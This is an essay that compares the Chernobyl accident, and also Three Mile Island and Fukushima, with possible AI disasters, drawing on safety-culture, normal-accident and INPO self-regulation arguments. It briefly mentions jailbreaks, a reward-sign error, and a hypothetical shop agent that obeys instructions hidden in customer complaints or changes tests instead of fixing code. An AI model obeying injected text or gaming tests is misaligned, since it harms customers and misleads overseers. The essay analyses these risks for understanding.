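# Nuclear accidents and AI accidents: do the lessons of Chernobyl apply to AI?

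## What happened at Chernobyl and what people mean by an AI Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and caught fire, releasing radioactive material. *The Chernobyl accident*, an overview by the United Nations committee that studies the effects of radiation (UNSCEAR), ranks it as the most serious accident in the history of the nuclear power industry. In recent years, researchers, company executives and officials who worry about artificial intelligence have warned of an "AI Chernobyl", which roughly means a single, visible and very harmful failure of an AI system.

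The comparison is with accidents at civil power stations, not with nuclear weapons, and people draw different conclusions from it. Some think today's AI companies have the same habits that led to Chernobyl. Others expect the companies to police each other, as American reactor operators have done since 1979, because one company's accident would hurt all of them. Still others think AI has too little in common with nuclear power to support either conclusion. All three views rely on some account of what went wrong in 1986. By 1992, international investigators had heavily revised the most familiar account, in which reckless operators switched off the safety systems.

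### How a reactor works

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks in two and releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reactor's power holds steady when k = 1, grows when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Reactivity, defined as ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from that steady state. Operators adjust it with control rods made of a material that absorbs neutrons, such as boron. Lowering the rods into the core slows the reaction, and raising them speeds it up. In an emergency, the operators or an automatic system drive all the rods in at once, which engineers call a scram.

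People can control this process only because some of the neutrons are late. Most, called prompt neutrons, appear at the instant of fission, but a small share (β), well under 1 per cent, emerges seconds later from the decay of the fragments. As long as the reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so the power changes slowly enough for rods to correct it. Above β, the reaction grows on the prompt neutrons alone, and the power can multiply many times over in a second. Engineers therefore often measure reactivity in units of β.

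Neutrons released by fission move too fast to split uranium efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. In most Western power reactors, ordinary water is both the moderator and the coolant. If the water boils off, the reactor loses its moderator and the reaction weakens by itself. Chernobyl's four units were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite is the moderator and water is only the coolant. No other type of reactor combines a graphite moderator with water cooling, according to the European Nuclear Society, and nobody built an RBMK outside the former Soviet Union.

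### The night of 25–26 April 1986

The accident began with a safety test. If the station lost its outside electricity, the pumps that push cooling water through the core would immediately need another source of power. The designers wanted to use the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after the steam stops. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without a test of this arrangement. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, says that the station had tried it in 1985 but the power ran down too fast, so the crew planned to test a new voltage regulator.

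*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, is the standard reconstruction of what followed. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It includes the full findings of a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg, the source of most of the exact times.

The crew began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April. By early afternoon the reactor was at about half its full thermal power of 3,200 megawatts, and at 14:00 the crew disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. At the same time, the controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to postpone the test. The reactor kept running at half power until 23:10, with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

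The long spell at half power and the later reductions caused xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly, to build up in the reactor. A running reactor constantly produces xenon. At steady power the neutrons destroy it as fast as it forms, but after a reduction in power it builds up for hours, which has much the same effect as gradually inserting extra control rods. The crew had to raise control rods to compensate.

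At 00:28 on 26 April, with the power near 500 MW, the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power fell to about 30 MW. The first official account blamed the drop on an operator's error, but Shteynberg's commission could not find the reason. Half an hour later the crew had brought the reactor back to 200 MW, where it stayed. The plan called for 700 MW, but they went ahead and changed the test on the spot to suit the lower power.

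To reach even 200 MW, the crew had pulled almost all of the 211 rods to the top. The rules required them to keep an operating reactivity margin equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, and to shut down at once if it fell lower. A calculation after the accident put the margin at 8 rods at 01:22:30. The crew did not have that figure, because the instruments and computer that worked it out were some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each run. They also did not know that they needed the margin to be able to stop the reactor. They thought the limit was there to keep the power even across a very large core, 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across.

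Shortly after 01:00 the operators also started the last two of the eight main cooling pumps. The extra flow left very little steam in the core, and the water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power would therefore turn a lot of water into steam, especially near the bottom of the core.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent over the next 35 seconds. The instruments recorded nothing that called for action. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency stop button, which sends the control rods into the core. Nobody has established why he pressed it then.

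Three seconds later the excess-power alarms went off. Calculations suggest that the power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. Fuel near the bottom of the core broke up, and several of the pressure tubes around it burst. The steam lifted the 2,000-tonne plate covering the reactor, tearing the remaining tubes and jamming the control rods about halfway down. The operating log entry for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that stopped before they were fully inserted. The explosion blew out the roof and started a graphite fire that, according to *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences*, burned for days while fallout drifted across Europe.

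### Why the stop button made things worse

Steam was half of the problem. In an RBMK reactor, graphite slows the neutrons whether or not there is water in the core, and the water's main effect on the reaction is to absorb some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer, so more steam means more power, which makes more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and say such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

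The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, which was true with fresh fuel because a new core also held many fixed absorbers. As the fuel burned, operators removed these absorbers to get more energy from each load. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the measured void effect rose from −0.22β with 211 absorbers in place to +5.1β with 32. Unit 4 had one left on the night of the accident. The designers had calculated that if an RBMK lost all its cooling water, the reactivity would first rise by 2β and then drop below zero, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations gave +5β, far more than control rods can counter in time.

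The design of the control rods also contributed to the accident. Below its absorbing section, each rod carried a length of graphite to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, inserting a rod to stop the reaction briefly sped it up in the lower part of the core.

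How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly inserted and could slow the reaction immediately. Shteynberg's commission cites calculations made after the accident. With a margin of about 30 rods, pressing the stop button sharply reduced reactivity. With 15, the legal minimum, reactivity fell by less than 1β over the first six seconds. With 7, pressing the button accelerated the reaction for the first eight of the 18 seconds needed for full insertion.

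On the commission's reading, the descending rods raised the power at the bottom of the core and turned the nearly boiling water there to steam, which raised the power further until the reactor was destroyed. The institute that had designed the reactor disagreed. Its calculations showed the same shift of power towards the bottom but not enough heat to wreck the fuel, and it argued that some other disturbance, perhaps in the pumps, must have come first. Modelling cannot settle the dispute because the results are extremely sensitive to the starting values. Within a 20 per cent uncertainty in the initial distribution of power, the number of fuel assemblies that overheat comes out as either 5 or 40. INSAG called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and went no further, sensibly reasoning that a flaw capable of destroying the reactor needed fixing whether or not it had caused the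 accident.

There was also little to hold the radioactivity in once the core had burst. Most Western power reactors stand inside a containment building, a sealed and reinforced shell. It is the outermost layer of defence in depth, a series of barriers each meant to hold if the one before it fails. An RBMK had separate sealed compartments around parts of the cooling circuit. The space around its core could take the steam from two burst tubes, but steam from more than two would lift the lid. The commission concluded that the designers had ignored a principle already well established abroad, but it did not claim that a full shell would have made the consequences much smaller, since nobody had done serious research on the question.

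### From operator error to safety culture

Soviet experts first publicly explained the accident in Vienna in late August 1986. They said the primary cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the crew. INSAG had little other information, and the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, largely accepted their account. The Soviet presentation had left out how the control rods behaved. Outside analysts seem to have worked this out themselves after their models failed to reproduce the power surge the Soviet experts had described, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

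On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who headed a group on RBMK reactor safety at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, wrote to the institute's director that the design of the core had caused the accident, not the actions of the staff. In June the director chaired two meetings of the council that reviewed the accident, and the council attributed it entirely to staff errors.

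By 1992 INSAG had withdrawn many of its accusations against the operators. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 MW or with all eight pumps. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling, and the disconnection played no part in the accident. INSAG-1 had said that one automatic shutdown signal, which the crew had blocked, "would have saved the reactor". But the signal would have inserted the same rods half a minute earlier, and INSAG-7 accepts that this might well have destroyed the reactor then. Shteynberg's commission added that an automatic power reduction from full power, with a legal margin of 26 rods, could have brought an RBMK to much the same state within about an hour, and that shutting it down from there could have had the same result.

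INSAG still faulted the crew, who had broken the rule on the rod margin, and it called the unapproved changes to the test reprehensible. But it used the same word about the flaw in the rods, which had long been known but not corrected. It now put much more weight on the design and on what it called safety culture, meaning the habits that determine whether an organisation puts safety first when it conflicts with output. It found safety culture lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers and regulators as much as at the plant. Until 1984, for example, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

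In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), Anatoly Dyatlov objected that even the revised account was inaccurate. He had been the plant's deputy chief engineer, and a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years for his part in the accident. Neither he nor the officials who supplied the first version were neutral witnesses.

The design flaws are hard to excuse because the designers had encountered both of them before. On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first Leningrad unit damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A ministry commission recognized that the reactor's own characteristics were involved, and in 1976 it recommended work on a faster shutdown system, but the plants didn't get one until after 1986. The managers of other RBMK stations never learned the real cause, and the staff at Chernobyl knew nothing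 of it.

Start-up tests in late 1983 showed the rod effect at the Ignalina station in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it planned to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. It never imposed the limit, nobody changed the operating instructions, and, in INSAG's words, "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have believed that the conditions that would make the effect matter could never occur. The designers announced the main remedies less than six weeks after the accident, which the commission took as a sign that they had understood the dangers well enough beforehand.

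### The toll

Figures for the Chernobyl death toll range from about thirty to hundreds of thousands, mainly because writers mix deaths that doctors have recorded with deaths that statisticians expect.

The recorded deaths are few. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* lists two immediate deaths, one of them from the explosion. UNSCEAR's 2008 report, quoted in an IAEA background document, found that 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome and 28 of them died of it. Another 19 had died of various causes by 2006. Radioactive iodine also gave several thousand people thyroid cancer, most of them children or adolescents at the time of the accident. The World Health Organization's *Chernobyl* (2005) reports about 4,000 cases and the deaths of at least nine children, while a GreenFacts digest gives 15 deaths.

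The figure of 4,000 deaths is a projection, and it matches the number of thyroid cases only by coincidence. Nuclear Engineering International's *consequences for health* breaks it down into 47 emergency workers and nine children who had already died, and 3,940 people who might yet die of cancer. The WHO expected 2,200 deaths among the roughly 200,000 emergency and recovery workers alone. Nobody can tell which cancer deaths radiation caused, because a cancer from radiation looks like any other. Researchers estimate the number from the doses people received and a standard risk per unit of dose, and the result depends on whom they include. Other projections for the most exposed populations of Ukraine, Russia and Belarus come to 9,000 or 10,000. Baverstock and Williams, writing twenty years after the accident, thought the official statements too comforting and argued that the focus on thyroid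 cancer had drawn attention away from other possible effects.

The accident displaced far more people than it killed. According to UNSCEAR, the authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and moved about 220,000 more in later years.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Two other accidents often come up in the same discussions. On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Engineers call any such melting or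 break-up of fuel "core damage", whether or not radioactivity escapes. Very little escaped at Three Mile Island, because the containment building held. A valve had stuck in the same way at a plant in Ohio in 1977, but the lesson had not reached the Pennsylvania crew. After the 1979 accident, American companies made substantial changes to their training, their control rooms and the way they shared experience. The foreword to INSAG-7 remarks that the Soviet Union had not acted on these lessons by 1986.

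The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment. Specialists call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. A reactor keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products are still decaying. Without pumps to cool them, three cores melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Nobody died of acute radiation syndrome, but the evacuation killed many elderly and sick people. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami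 might rise far above the height it had planned for, but had not raised its defences.

### What people mean by an "AI Chernobyl"

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. The weights are a file, so they are easy to copy. If a company publishes them for anyone to download, as some do, the model is called "open-weight". An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains models at or near the current limit of capability.

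Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies these systems, drew new attention to the phrase in the autumn of 2026. He predicted in an interview with *The Guardian* that "our own Chernobyl" would come at the end of that year or in the next. According to UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, he meant something like an AI-assisted attack on electricity generation or a week-long halt of the financial system, caused by an AI acting on its own or under the direction of criminals. Madsen (2026), in *AI-godfather slår alarm*, told Danish readers of a catastrophe that could paralyse whole societies.

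In this use, "Chernobyl" stands for an amount of harm, but only loosely. The accident killed a few dozen people whom doctors could identify, may kill thousands whom they cannot, and drove more than 300,000 from their homes. An AI accident "on the scale of Chernobyl" could therefore be almost anything from a bad train crash to a regional disaster. An AI accident that shut down banks for a week might kill few people directly and still cost more than most industrial accidents. Anyone who uses the phrase in this sense should at least say whether they are measuring deaths, displacement or financial loss, and preferably give a figure.

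Hinton also hoped that the event might make world leaders pay attention. People who study AI risk call this a warning shot, an accident whose visible but limited harm alerts people to a larger danger. In this second sense, an AI Chernobyl is defined by how the public and governments react, almost regardless of the death toll. Executives tend to use the term this way, but they fear that the reaction would turn against AI. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, which draws on reporting by *The Economist*, describes industry leaders who fear that one horrific and highly visible event could taint the whole field. The same article quotes Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, who prefers the example of the *Hindenburg*, the airship whose fire in 1937 ended public interest in airships. UNIAN also cites an October 2026 Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing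 for a first AI disaster, most likely a large cyberattack, that would push governments to impose strict limits.

In an older and more literal sense, an AI Chernobyl would be an accident that happened for the same kinds of reason as Chernobyl: a known defect that the designers left in place, operators who did not know about it, pressure to keep producing, and a regulator too weak to object. Flash's *Σήμα κινδύνου από κορυφαίους ερευνητές για καταστροφές επιπέδου Τσέρνομπιλ*, a Greek report on warnings by American and Chinese researchers, includes some worries of this kind. Engineers rely on AI-written code that they do not understand, which passes the basic tests but hides faults that appear only in rare conditions. The RBMK's shutdown system similarly did what its operators expected until they used it with nearly all the rods at the top.

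An event can easily fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Three Mile Island shared some of Chernobyl's causes and had a large effect on public opinion, but released almost no radioactive material. If criminals attacked a power grid using a model that worked exactly as designed, the attack might match Chernobyl in damage and political effect while sharing none of its causes. If the blackout Hinton predicted happens, we would still need to examine what went on inside AI companies to know whether they had repeated the Soviet nuclear industry's mistakes.

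## The case that the causes of Chernobyl are present in AI development

People who believe that AI companies are repeating the mistakes behind Chernobyl are comparing organisations, not claiming that an AI model is much like a reactor. The physics of the RBMK made the explosion possible, but the designers had also left known flaws in place without warning the operators, the plants were under pressure to keep producing, and the regulator was in no position to object. A software company can have the same problems. On this view, if AI developers rush their products out, withhold bad news, answer to weak regulators and add safety features to systems that are unsafe underneath, they will sooner or later have an accident of the same kind, even if the damage looks nothing like a reactor fire.

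*Invisible Risk* (Saarinen, 2026) makes the most general version of the argument. It compares the civilian nuclear industry after the Second World War with the AI industry today. Saarinen argues that both combine a technology that is hard to see into, a race between countries, weak early regulation and suppressed warnings. Saarinen treats Chernobyl as a "critical case", one studied closely because it should reveal how such failures happen in general. The paper concludes that such disasters are "institutionally produced, not accidental", and recommends independent oversight and compulsory incident reporting.

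This comparison is between whole industries, so it makes only a broad claim about AI companies, that the same risk factors are increasingly visible among them. Bad institutions probably make a catastrophe more likely, but we cannot tell from Chernobyl alone how much more likely. The other RBMK stations had the same type of reactor and the same silence about its flaws, and they did not explode.

### Pressure, with or without competitors

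*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that organisations can fail badly even without competition. Chernobyl was a state-run plant with no foreign rivals. The space race had largely ended by January 1986, when the shuttle *Challenger* was lost. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which also had no competitors to beat, accidentally released anthrax spores and killed at least 66 people. Many people who worry about AI safety blame competition between companies, but if the paper is right, slowing the AI race would remove only one source of danger.

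But an organisation without competitors can still be in a hurry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noted in *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (1989) that if the crew had missed this chance to run their test, they would have waited more than a year for the next one. It was also the last night shift before a holiday. AI companies face similar deadlines as well as competition.

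Hendrycks and his co-authors cite an accident at OpenAI as evidence. Researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text by raising a score called the reward. While tidying the code, somebody reversed the reward's sign, so the training pushed the model towards whatever people liked least. It ran overnight, and nobody stopped it as the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The mistake did no lasting harm, and OpenAI's researchers described it openly in a paper, unlike Soviet officials after the Leningrad accident of 1975. The accident still shows that a tiny error can reverse a system's behaviour while nobody is watching.

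The rest of their evidence is less direct. They cite an estimate that researchers publish fifty papers on making AI more capable for every one on making it safer, but that describes a research field rather than a company's habits. Their most detailed example of a weak safety culture is plausible but fictional. In this short story, a company's chief risk officer objects to a new model, loses the argument and resigns, but cannot speak publicly because of an agreement not to criticise the company.

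### Safety devices on an unsafe design

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and acquires most of its skills. They leave alignment, which means getting the model to behave in line with human values, until the second stage. For example, they may ask people to rate the model's answers and then reward the kind people prefer.

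*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares this second stage to the safety devices on early reactors. In its account, the first reactor engineers concentrated on getting any power out of fission. Their designs had serious weaknesses, and they added devices to control them. The devices generally worked but could fail in exceptional circumstances, as they did at Chernobyl. Engineers then put much more effort into reactors that are safe by design, and Aydin and his co-authors want AI developers to do the same before they have a comparable accident.

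Their evidence concerns the models rather than the companies' conduct. Users can "jailbreak" even leading models by wording a request so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the people doing it don't intend to. These weaknesses do resemble that of the RBMK's control rods, which failed when the operators most needed them.

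As a remedy, Aydin and his co-authors propose putting values into the training text from the first word. All of the text would be written from the viewpoint of a single "I" who learns from teachers and relatives, starting with simple matters and moving on to hard ones. They hope this would make the model's skills and values difficult to separate. They present the idea as a sketch and accept that it may only be an extra layer of protection. It is also awkwardly circular, because existing models would have to rewrite the text, and the new model would then learn its values from models with the kind of alignment that Aydin and his co-authors distrust. They reply that such models behave well enough as long as nobody is attacking them.

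The history of the RBMK only partly supports their analogy. After 1986, Soviet engineers repaired the remaining reactors rather than scrapping them. They added fixed absorbers, changed the fuel and redesigned the control rods, and Russia went on running RBMKs for decades. Repairs to a bad design can evidently achieve a good deal. But those engineers could calculate and measure how each change affected the void coefficient. AI developers have no comparable number for how firmly a model holds its values, so it is hard to know whether a repair or a new design has worked.

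### Secrecy and the handling of bad news

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, see the closest parallel to the Soviet Union in China. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), they argue that authoritarian governments turn accidents into disasters. Officials suppress bad news because reporting it puts their careers at risk, and the problem grows. Afterwards, censors remove the disaster from public memory, which Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia", so nobody can press for reform.

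Drexel and Kelley support their argument with a long list of cases. Chinese authorities covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. They connect this record with China's enthusiasm for new technology. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said these conditions made China a hotbed for AI catastrophe, much as the Soviet Union had been for nuclear catastrophe.

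Hardly any of Drexel and Kelley's evidence is about Chinese AI companies. They name no accident at one, and they concede that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis and that the United States, as the leader in the field, also ran a high risk of damaging failures. Much of their evidence concerns what officials did after something had gone wrong. That is a good reason to expect a Chinese AI accident to spread further than it should, but a weaker reason to expect one to happen. The Soviet silence about a known reactor defect before Chernobyl is a more relevant precedent for how an accident could start.

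The Chinese debate has also changed since 2023. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, described a "significant shift" in how people in China's AI sector discussed safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later described CnAISDA, a network of existing Chinese institutions that advises the government on AI and represents China abroad. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In *Global Times* (2026), a researcher at a state think tank said that avoiding an AI "Chernobyl moment" was an urgent test for the world and that outside evaluators should check what companies report about their own models. People in China can clearly discuss AI safety in public, but public statements by senior figures do not establish whether an engineer at a Chinese company could safely report a serious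 defect.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

None of these arguments is supported by an inside account of an AI company like the one Shteynberg's commission compiled on the Soviet nuclear industry. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a way to judge a system without such an account. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are.

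The first property Perrow looked for is complex interaction, in which parts of a system affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Hendrycks and his co-authors recount that at Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed the position of valves in the emergency water supply, and the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. An engineering diagram would not show that a maintenance tag could contribute to a loss of cooling. The second property is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so people do not have enough time to deal with the surprises that complex interaction produces.

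Perrow thought no organisation could manage both complex interactions and tight coupling well. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but in a tightly coupled system they also need to carry out rehearsed orders at once. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

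Chernobyl only partly fits normal accident theory. The reactor's coupling was extremely tight, with power multiplying in seconds, and the crew could not see how xenon, low power and raised control rods were interacting. But the designers had already seen the danger the rods posed, whereas nobody can foresee the particular chain of events in a normal accident. If the main danger from AI is neglected warnings, better organisations could prevent much of the harm, but if it is accidents that nobody can foresee, the sensible response may be not to build certain systems at all.

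Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful than Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff at these organisations study near misses, report their own mistakes and rehearse for surprises. They handle Perrow's dilemma by having senior staff give the orders on ordinary days and letting whoever knows most about the problem take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI companies to adopt these habits, but warn that they are not a cure-all.

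Judging between the two camps is hard because serious accidents are rare, and a good record may owe a lot to luck. The NRC noted that Chernobyl had an excellent reputation for getting the job done.

To see how the two theories apply to an ordinary use of AI, suppose an online shop has an agent repair its payment software overnight. The agent reads customers' complaints, edits the code, runs the tests and puts the new version on the live site.

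The interactions are complex in Perrow's sense. Engineers think of complaints as information, but the agent may treat a sentence in one as an instruction, which lets any customer direct it. An agent whose task is to make the tests pass may change the tests instead of fixing the fault. If the shop adds a second agent to check the first, that agent can also misread a complaint.

The shop, on the other hand, largely controls the coupling. If the agent publishes its changes immediately, it could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount before anyone wakes up. If the shop holds each change until the morning, tries it on a few customers and keeps the old version ready, the same mistake would do little harm. A reactor's designers can't slow down a chain reaction in this way. However, the shop bought the agent to save time, and every check uses up some of the time saved. Commercial pressure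 will therefore tend to tighten the coupling, especially after a few months without trouble.

The shop could easily meet part of the high-reliability test by logging every near miss and letting any employee switch off the agent without asking permission. It would find it much harder to build the knowledge that high-reliability organisations depend on. An aircraft carrier's crew trains for years on equipment that behaves in much the same way every day, but the shop's agent runs on a model that its supplier cannot fully explain and may replace within months. An engineer who has learned how the old model tends to fail might have to start again with the new one.

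### Was Chernobyl a Soviet exception?

One objection to this argument is that Chernobyl was a Soviet failure with little to teach anyone else. The NRC took roughly this view of American commercial reactors in 1989, when it judged that their designs had largely anticipated the causes of the accident and concluded that "no immediate changes are needed" in the rules for their design or operation. These reactors generally had a negative void coefficient, so they could not suffer the same kind of power surge, and they had containment buildings. The NRC did recommend more work on operator training, emergency planning and accidents at low power, and much of that work had started before 1986.

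The NRC's case is strong on reactors and weaker on organisations. The NRC finished its assessment three years before INSAG-7 appeared, and took its facts mainly from the early accounts that blamed the crew. It did not consider poor attitudes to safety among American staff a serious concern, but it acknowledged that it had not evaluated attitudes directly. It inferred them from training, procedures and inspections. It also admitted that it knew too little about Soviet management to compare it properly with American management.

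The same review found gaps in the American rules. For example, some plants could rely on their steam generators to cool a reactor in hot shutdown without having to keep the generators' backup water supply working. The NRC expected operators to have time to notice and correct a problem. It was probably right, since operators have far more time to respond when a reactor is shut down than when an RBMK is running out of control. But the RBMK's designers had also relied on operators to keep the reactor out of its dangerous states.

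Some Americans drew a broader lesson from the start. In January 1987 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, wrote to the NRC's chairman that the most important lesson of Chernobyl was to make sure that managers and staff were competent and motivated to run each plant safely (ACRS, 1987). It added that existing methods of estimating risk did not deal properly with people who broke the rules. Others doubted that the regulator was as vigilant as it claimed. POGO's *The NRC's Abdication of Responsibility* (1999), based on a two-year investigation, accused the NRC of leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly twenty years. POGO is a campaigning watchdog group, and no American power reactor had melted down in that time, but the organisational argument gives us reason to worry about a regulator that puts up with known problems for that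 long.

Fukushima is much harder to reconcile with the idea of a Soviet exception. Japan was a democracy with a free press, a private company owned the plant, and the reactors were of an American type with containment. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission found that the relationship between Tokyo Electric Power and the regulator, NISA, amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. The commission blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government, and years of complacency about known risks. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Soviet safety committee had once belonged to the ministry responsible for the RBMK.

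The commission called the Fukushima accident man-made, even though a tsunami had set it off. But World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) reported that the commission had singled out no organisation and had blamed Japanese culture. Other countries can use that conclusion as an excuse to treat Fukushima as a Japanese exception, just as Chernobyl had been treated as a Soviet one. A simpler explanation, which also covers Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, is that somebody had evidence of the danger beforehand, but either it didn't reach the people who needed it or the people who had it didn't act on it.

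Yet these similar failings had very different results. Acute radiation syndrome killed workers at Chernobyl but nobody at Fukushima. Organisations left the hazard in place, but the design of the reactor largely determined what happened once an accident began. The claim that Chernobyl was caused by organisations rather than physics is therefore too strong.

For AI, the more useful lesson from Japan may be how a regulator loses its independence. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, a paper on the use of AI inside nuclear plants, Verma and Williams (2025) attribute regulatory capture to a lack of legal, financial and organisational separation between regulators and those who promote a technology. They also want regulators to have enough expertise of their own. An AI regulator that relied on the companies for its test results and most of its specialists would fall short of that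 standard, even in a democracy.

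## The case that one company's accident harms all, so companies will police each other

Companies in the same industry might police each other better than regulators do. Regulators often know less than the companies they supervise, and in the Soviet Union and Japan they were too close to the industry to challenge it. Other companies understand the technology, and if the public will blame all of them for one company's accident, they have a strong reason to prevent it. American reactor operators have inspected each other on this principle since 1979, and their system has become a popular model for people who want AI companies to police themselves.

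### Hostages of each other

The best-known account of the American system is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and found that safety practices before Three Mile Island had been appalling. Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", and many ran a reactor much as they ran a coal-fired power station.

After the accident, a utility with a spotless record faced the same frightened public and the same prospect of new rules as the owner of the melted reactor. It could lose its whole investment in nuclear power because of a mistake at another company's plant. Running its own reactors well was no longer enough to protect that investment, so it needed some way to make the worst operators improve.

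The utilities also hoped to head off stricter regulation by the NRC. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the government to set strict standards, but it said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO.

### How INPO works

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) considered whether oil companies could copy INPO, and described its methods in detail. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

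An inspection team has about 20 members. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on the site and another week or two writing its report and going over it with INPO's president. It watches the operators handle emergencies in a simulator and looks at how the plant deals with its own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want staff to think that ticking every box makes a plant safe. It pays its own employees about what the industry would, which few government agencies can do.

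If the team finds something other plants should know about, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the site. INPO guards the grades even more closely. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade of every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 per cent get a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent get a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 has to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A plant with a 5 shuts down, but by 2011 INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1 in front of all the guests and doesn't mention the others.

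These meetings seem to hold the executives' attention. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors in Michigan, but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. A chief executive who hears that another company is taking too many risks may also lend it experts.

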